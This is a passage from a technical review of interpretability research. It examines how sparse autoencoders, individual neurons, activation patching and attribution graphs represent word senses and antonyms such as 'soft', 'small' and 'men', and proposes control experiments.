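Twenty dimensions are less than 1% of the MLP activations in either model, so the effect of word form seems to be concentrated in a small part of them. The paper's main text reports that the gap shrank by 37% to 51%, but those percentages describe the ratio. The gap itself fell by 61% in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia-1B. The paper also reports that same-word similarity rose and synonym similarity fell, which would widen the gap. These reported changes fit the table much better with their signs reversed.

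The small number of words is a bigger problem. The directions came from only 62 words, whose difference vectors span at most 62 dimensions, so removing 50 directions leaves little that separates those words from their synonyms. If the test used the same words, the removal would make them more similar to their synonyms almost by construction. The starting ratio of 0.65 suggests that the test used a smaller set than the main dataset, where GPT-2's ratios average about 0.48. Finding the directions on half of the words and removing them from the other half would show whether they apply to word form in general.

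Ait Hou and Hwa also applied the distinction to ROME, a method that changes one fact in a model by editing the weights of a single MLP layer. They edited a prediction for one sense of a word and measured the damage to the other sense. Protecting the sense-blind neurons raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, and editing only those neurons lowered it to 0.512. The gain of about 4% is small but statistically significant (p = 0.002). Protecting an equal number of random neurons would show how much of the gain depends on the classification.

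### Does each sense have its own feature?

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) tested only the strongest SAE feature for each word. It used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half the pairs the word has the same sense in both sentences, and in the other half it has different senses, such as "space" for the universe and for a gap between teeth. An SAE passes if the word's strongest feature is the same in both sentences of a same-sense pair and different in those of a different-sense pair.

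Minegishi and colleagues found that accuracy in GPT-2 rose with dictionary size, then levelled off at about 64 features per activation dimension. This is compatible with the finding that a bigger dictionary doesn't help. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 features have about 43 and 171 features per dimension, and most of that range lies beyond the point where accuracy levelled off.

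Some of their scores are easy to satisfy without distinguishing any senses. Two useless SAEs show how:

| Strongest feature | Passes same-sense pairs | Passes different-sense pairs | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | almost 0% | almost 100% | 50% | almost 0 |
| The same for every input | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.67 |

F1 reflects both how often same-sense pairs share a feature and how often pairs that share a feature have the same sense. An SAE with one dominant feature, a little like feature 5132, scores 0.67 even if it can't distinguish senses at all. Minegishi and colleagues used F1 to rank the functions that determine which features are active, and the standard one (ReLU) scored higher than two newer alternatives. That ranking would be more convincing if accuracy gave the same order.

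Minegishi and colleagues report that features from attention outputs separate different senses best, and conclude that attention helps to distinguish them. But those features had the lowest F1, so they may differ between any two sentences, whether or not the sense changes. The researchers warn that a random sparse autoencoder reaches the maximum score on different-sense pairs.

A pair of word uses can also pass the test when one of the features tracks spelling rather than meaning. The researchers listed the next tokens promoted by the strongest feature for each of two uses of "ball". For the ball used in sport, these included "player" and "handler". For the formal dance, the top token was "oons", which completes "balloons". The pair counts as a success because the features differ, even though the feature for the dance seems to have nothing to do with dancing. The researchers acknowledge that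 the strongest feature doesn't always reflect the word's meaning.

### What it means for a neuron to have one job

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed too polysemantic to study directly, a view several researchers disputed in late 2026. Their findings don't show whether a neuron tracks a word or its meaning. Cammarata counts roughly 90% of neurons as having one main job and about 7% as having two related jobs, with 2% to 4% still unexplained. A neuron for the word "soft" in every sense and a neuron for soft surfaces would both count as having one main job.

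In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that letter sequence. Cammarata calls such growth recursive generalization and thinks it explains most apparent polysemanticity. A few examples can't establish whether a neuron like this tracks spelling or meaning, because "diy" would suggest spelling and "do it yourself" would suggest meaning.

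Tigges and colleagues judge neurons by what activates them and what later components do with their output, rather than by how similar the inputs look. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is too easy for a word like "soft", because the description "the word soft" would do well on it without distinguishing a soft pillow from a soft voice.

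Shone and Dunlap, who found the neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated settings, estimate that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute to different concepts on different inputs. They read each neuron's output with the J-lens, which uses average gradients to estimate which words an internal vector makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy gradients at some positions distort that average, and proposed an improved version. Even a perfect lens of this kind would return only words, so a neuron that promotes "soft" would get the same reading for either sense of the word.

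Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an MLP neuron's output is its activation multiplied by one fixed vector. A neuron with the same activation for "soft" after "pillow" and after "voice" therefore has the same output in both cases. It can contribute to both answers, but something else must determine whether the model answers "hard" or "loud".

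Not everyone accepts that neurons are so readable. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary of press coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Circuits in larger models may therefore be harder to trace even if each neuron is easy to describe.

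### Adding sense vectors to a model

Another approach is to give a model explicit senses and then change them. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, present a method called ACROS, which leaves a trained model unchanged and adds a second pathway beside it. The pathway turns each token into several sense vectors and uses the context to weight them. It then adds the mixture to the model's final vector:

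new vector = original vector + g × weighted sum of sense vectors

The number g starts at 0, so the combined model initially behaves exactly like the original. Training then adjusts g and the sense vectors. In a model with 360 million parameters, one vector for "article" is closest to words for published writing, another to words for news, and a third to words for law. Cruz and Aji used the weights to choose dictionary senses for 7,253 words in context and scored 64.95. This is higher than the 56.24 the original model scored by rating the definitions directly, but slightly lower than the 65.2 from always choosing the first sense in WordNet.

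To steer the model, they strengthened one sense vector by 20% and checked whether good substitutes for the word, such as "story" for "article", became more likely. They did in 89.8% of 5,161 cases when the vector was chosen by its effect on the model's own top predictions, compared with 50.6% for a random vector. But any increase counted as a success, and the average relative increase was about 0.1%, which would raise a combined probability of 10% to 10.01%. Choosing the vector this way also favours words that the model already expected. A harder test would use sentences in which the model prefers the wrong sense.

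Even a large effect would be weak evidence about the original model's circuit, because the original model made its predictions without this pathway. The sense vectors show that researchers can add a usable division into senses, but the model itself may divide the word differently or not at all.

### Patching a direction that the model doesn't use

A researcher could instead look for a sense direction in the model's activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by training a direction so that patching along it changes the answer. For "soft", it could find a direction that switches the answer from "hard" to "loud". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed that such a switch doesn't prove that the model uses the direction.

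A network with three hidden neurons shows why. For an input x of 1 or −1, the neurons have the values x, x and 0, and the output is the first plus twice the third. Normally, only the first neuron affects the output. The second varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the third would affect the output but is always 0. Now suppose we patch the sum of the second and third neurons from the run with x = −1 into the run with x = 1.

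| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, unpatched | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = −1, unpatched | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| x = 1, sum patched | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The sum must fall from 1 to −1, and a patch along this direction divides the change equally between the second and third neurons. This activates the third neuron, and the output changes as if the patch had acted on the right mechanism, although the first neuron's activation stays the same. Patching the second or third neuron alone, or both in full, would not change the output.

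The same paper reports a real case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The patch was meant to change the model's information about name order so that it would choose the wrong name. A value of 100% in the table means the model no longer prefers the right name, and a higher value means it prefers the wrong one. The unused part of a direction is the part the next set of weights ignores.

| What the patch replaced | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers reversed |
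|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| A learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unused part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unused part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP layer, the learned direction works mostly because of a part that the model ignores, and replacing the entire layer has a slight opposite effect. In the residual stream, removing the unused part makes little difference, as expected if the model uses that direction. The paper also proved that a patch along one MLP direction is equivalent to a weight edit of the kind ROME makes. A successful edit for one sense of "bank" therefore doesn't prove that the edited layer stored that sense.

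Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even good explanations can meet Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov et al. trained and tested their directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, which can activate hidden pathways.

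Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models to test how easily DAS would use them. The pathways stayed silent on every ordinary test prompt. In a pronoun task, when DAS could train on the altered model, most of its successes depended on a planted pathway. The share was 81% to 100% for pathways that drive neurons outside their usual range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on such unusual activity. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% on subject–verb agreement, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to be genuine. Their check can also miss pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range. The problem is therefore easy to create and may be rare in ordinary patching, but it could be common when a search has to avoid the real mechanism.

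A larger effect can also mislead. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that when a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts and patches them one at a time, the changes in output sum to the change from patching everything at once, as long as the model responds roughly linearly. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. Patching the whole MLP layer had an effect of −8%, so the 46.7% effect found there implies that the rest of the layer contributed about −55%. Training for the largest effect tends to select such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz gave DAS a target effect to match instead, most of the excess disappeared.

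### Before calling a feature a sense feature

Suppose a feature is active for "soft" after "pillow" and inactive for "soft" after "voice". It could represent the texture sense, the topic of pillows, or one particular use of the word. Testing two more words can distinguish these possibilities. The activations below are invented.

| "soft" after "pillow" | "soft" after "voice" | "plush" after "pillow" | "white" after "pillow" | Likely interpretation |
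|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | The word "soft" |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Softness of texture |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The word "soft" in one sense |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Pillows as a topic |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Something more general |

Only the second and third rows justify the name "sense feature", and the third is tied to a single word. A feature for texture in general might also be active for "hard" after "pillow", so that phrase belongs in the test too. The following checks would make the label more secure:

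1. **Use new sentences.** Choose the feature on one set of sentences and test it on another, with different cue nouns. Aim for well over ten sentences per sense.
2. **Check how often it is active.** Compare its activity on "soft" with its activity on ordinary text. A feature that is active on half of all inputs needs a much broader label.
3. **Ablate it, and then ablate random features.** Match the random features for number and activity, and repeat the draw many times. Removing a texture feature should lower "hard" on pillow prompts and leave "loud" almost unchanged on voice prompts. Report each change in logits as well as any ratio.
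4. **Patch the whole activation as well.** If a learned direction has a much larger effect than the whole layer or residual-stream vector that contains it, check whether the patch drives later neurons outside their normal range.
5. **Vary the strength.** Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. A direction that raises "hard" at one strength may do something unrelated at another, so its label should state the range over which it works.

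## Reading attribution graphs for antonym prompts

An attribution graph maps how features or neurons affect one another and the output on a single prompt. Its nodes are the features or neurons, and its edges are estimates of their direct effects. The method needs no counterfactual prompt, but the researcher still has to choose which output to explain. If a word has two opposites, that choice can determine which contrast appears in the graph.

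### How researchers build a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparse features that imitates a model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For the prompt under study, they add error nodes to cover whatever the features fail to reproduce, and they freeze the attention patterns at the original model's values. This makes the direct effects between features linear:

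edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

To build an attribution graph, researchers start from an output token and trace the effects on it back to the words of the prompt. They then prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. With the default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, and the graph explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers group similar ones by hand into supernodes, which become the boxes in a published diagram.

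The substitute network gives the same output as the original model on that prompt, but it may compute it by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs had a similar structure, with separate parts for the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the language. To test this division, they replaced one part at a time.

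| Part | Location | Replacement | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, final position | Features for synonyms | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Early layers, at "small" | Heat features from "hot" | An opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, final position | Features for another language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

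The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, which is good evidence that the languages share them. However, the synonym swap changed the answer only when the new features reached an unnatural strength, about four times their usual activation. Lindsey and colleagues set them to six times.

The operand swap matters most for a word like "soft". Many features seemed to respond simply to the words "small" and "hot", and Lindsey and colleagues chose the ones for size and heat because those features most influenced the answer in the graph. If they had traced "hard" as the opposite of "soft", the same rule would probably have selected texture features, even if loudness features were also active.

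Pruning can remove active features from an attribution graph. Of the 27 features in the shared multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of those remained in all three pruned graphs. The simplified French diagram also omits a "predict size" group because its effect was weaker than the others'. A feature's absence from a diagram is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use it.

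### The step that frozen attention hides

The graphs contained edges from "small" to "large" but couldn't show why the model made that change. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the antonym features affect where attention heads attend, and a graph with frozen attention patterns can't show that effect.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the French prompt to fill this gap. A head's attention score depends on the position doing the attending (the query) and the position it attends to (the key). They split the score into contributions from pairs of features:

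contribution of a pair = query featureᵀ · W · key feature

Here W is a matrix computed from the head's weights, and each feature is a vector scaled by its activation. A limited set of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". Suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made the model much less likely to answer "grand", and it began to predict "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. The heads may resemble the antonym heads that researchers have found from weights alone.

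Kamath and colleagues describe "peu" and "faible" as synonyms of "petit". But "peu" usually means "little" or "few", and "faible" means "weak" or "low", so both concern quantity or strength more than physical size. This may be weak evidence that "petit" activates qualities other than the size shown in the diagram, though they didn't test that.

For "soft", freezing attention could hide the choice of sense as well as the antonym step. A cue such as "voice" might select the sense by changing what an attention head copies from "soft". The graph would then show loudness features at the final position, but not why they were active there instead of texture features.

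### Neurons for size, speed and temperature

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated Anthropic's study with individual neurons and found the middle-layer antonym neurons in Llama mentioned earlier. (It says Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic's paper says Claude 3.5 Haiku.) Its 54 prompts asked for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages. Each graph traced the sum of the five highest logits and kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum.

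To find neurons for a property such as temperature, the researchers calculated each neuron's AUROC, the probability that it contributes more on a randomly chosen temperature prompt than on a randomly chosen prompt of another kind. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and they investigated neurons at 0.9 or above and 0.1 or below. Hundreds of neurons strongly distinguished the language, and tens distinguished the word or its semantic axis (size, speed or temperature).

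| Neuron | Axis | AUROC | Average contribution on that axis | Average contribution on the other axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14, 2801 | Size | 1.000 | 1.05% | 0.00% |
| Layer 16, 8263 | Speed | 0.972 | 1.13% | 0.00% |
| Layer 14, 13885 | Temperature | 1.000 | 1.04% | 0.00% |
| Layer 21, 4920 | Temperature | 0.976 | −0.14% | −2.27% |

The last neuron shows why a high AUROC isn't enough to justify a label. It contributes almost nothing on temperature prompts and lowers the traced logits on the others, so it separates the two kinds of prompt without appearing to represent temperature. It also passes the test for size, with an AUROC of 0.054.

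The study found no single neuron for the antonym relation itself. The model may still have a general antonym mechanism that the graphs don't show, because they also freeze attention, and in Claude the step from "small" to "large" seems to depend on attention. The mechanism could also be spread over several neurons. The study reports no steering test of the antonym neurons, so the evidence that they control the answer is weaker than for the features in Claude.

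Each of the six words also has only one axis in this dataset, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when one word activates two. "Size", for example, means the prompts about "big" and "small".

### The opposite of "men"

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) used a word with two plausible axes of opposition in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 178 million parameters on five languages, varying the share of English from 20% to 90%, and asked each model for the opposite of "men". They pruned the graphs to the features that accounted for 80% of the effect on the final logit.

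The graphs suggested two competing routes, one through features that Harrasse and colleagues labelled "Men&Women", which led to "women", and another through "Men" features, which copied "men" from the prompt. When a model failed, the "Men&Women" features were usually missing or only weakly active. In Arabic, for example, they were missing from the model trained on 90% English but present in the models trained on 50% English or less.

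They then strengthened the answering route and weakened the copying route by adding a vector to the residual stream:

added vector = α × sum of the features' output vectors

They tried values of α from 1 to 30 for "Men&Women" and from −30 to −1 for "Men". The best values corrected every failure they examined. This shows the features can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the two routes normally compete. A vector built from "Men&Women" features may raise "women" directly, and changing both routes together doesn't show whether either change alone would have been enough.

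The opposite of "men" can be "women", by gender, or "boys", by age. The study treats "women" as the right answer, so "boys" would count as a failure, and a strong enough push towards "women" would seem to fix it. The label "Men&Women" doesn't show whether the grouped features represent gender or age, because a feature for adults could also be active on text about men and women and end up in that group.

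### What a second axis should do to a graph

None of these studies compared graphs for two rival opposites of one word, so we can only infer how a second axis affects a graph. As an invented example, suppose that for the prompt "The opposite of soft is", three groups of nodes directly affect the logits of "hard" and "loud". Pruning keeps the groups with the largest absolute effects until they account for at least 80% of the total.

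| Group | "hard" | "loud" | "hard" + "loud" | "hard" − "loud" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an opposite | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Texture | 5 | −1 | 4 | 6 |
| Loudness | −1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| Groups kept | Request, texture | Request, loudness | Request, texture | Texture, loudness |

The model's top answer is "hard", so most researchers would trace "hard" and get a tidy graph of texture. Tracing "loud" on the same prompt gives an equally tidy graph of loudness. Only tracing the difference between the two answers' scores keeps both axes, but it drops the request for an opposite, which raises both answers. Using another valid opposite as a foil hides a shared component in the same way. Tracing the sum of the scores, which resembles the target in the neuron study, loses loudness because the loudness group raises one answer and lowers the other.

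The negative effects in the table are plausible, because Ameisen and colleagues found a similar effect in a smaller model. When they traced the completion of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they found that basketball features raised "basketball" and lowered "football".

A cut-off for individual nodes can remove an axis that is strong overall. Suppose the traced logits add up to 40, so a cut-off of 0.5% is 0.2. One texture neuron that contributes 0.5 stays in the graph. Four loudness neurons that contribute 0.15 each disappear, although together they contribute 0.6. The axis neurons in the table for Llama contributed only about twice the cut-off on average, so the neurons of a weaker second axis could easily fall below it.

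An axis can also go missing before pruning. If the transcoder has no feature for loudness, the contribution of loudness ends up in an error node, which researchers can't interpret.

### When one label covers two axes

Even if both axes survive pruning, grouping can hide one of them. Ameisen and colleagues group features that share whatever matters for the prompt, even if their meanings are otherwise unrelated. Their "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy". This is reasonable when only one meaning affects the answer, but a group labelled "soft" could contain texture and loudness features that promote different answers.

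In the invented example, combining those two groups gives +4 for "hard" and +2 for "loud". The diagram would show one concept that supports both opposites and hide that each axis lowers the other's answer. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a group to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. Checking this for both "hard" and "loud" would expose the mixture. Checking only "hard" could miss it, because a loudness feature might have no effect on that word.

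*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes another check, which measures each feature's activity on extra prompts and groups features that behave alike. For "soft", the extra prompts would have to include both textures and sounds, because prompts only about fabrics and pillows would give no positive evidence of what a loudness feature represents.

### An intervention that would separate the axes

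A researcher could test the prediction that texture and loudness features have separate effects on the answer to "The opposite of soft is". They could trace the logits for "hard" and "loud" and the difference between the two, then combine the nodes from all three graphs before grouping them. Texture features should be active on "soft" and "firm" but not "noisy", and loudness features on "soft" and "noisy" but not "firm". The groups should exclude late features that directly promote "hard" or "loud", because removing those would change the answer whether or not texture and loudness have separate effects.

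The next step is to set each group to zero in the original model. Attention patterns have to be free to change, because freezing them would block part of the antonym mechanism. If the effects simply add up, the invented example predicts these logits:

| Group removed | "hard" | "loud" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 |
| Texture | 3 | 7 |
| Loudness | 9 | 3 |
| Request for an opposite | 4 | 2 |

Removing the texture group should switch the answer to "loud", and removing the loudness group should strengthen "hard". If removing either group lowers both answers by similar amounts, the groups probably represent "soft" in general. Removing the request group should lower both opposites and may make a synonym such as "gentle" the top answer, as happened with "petit". Matched random groups would again serve as the control.

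The loudness result would also test pruning, which removed the loudness group from the "hard" graph as unimportant, even though removing the group from the model would halve the logit of "loud". Repeating the experiment with "pillow" and "voice" as cues would show whether each axis matters mainly in its own context.

The same design would work for "men". Gender features could come from prompts about "king" and "queen", and age features from prompts about "adults" and "children". If suppressing the gender features makes "boys" overtake "women", the model has a second axis that the label "Men&Women" doesn't describe.
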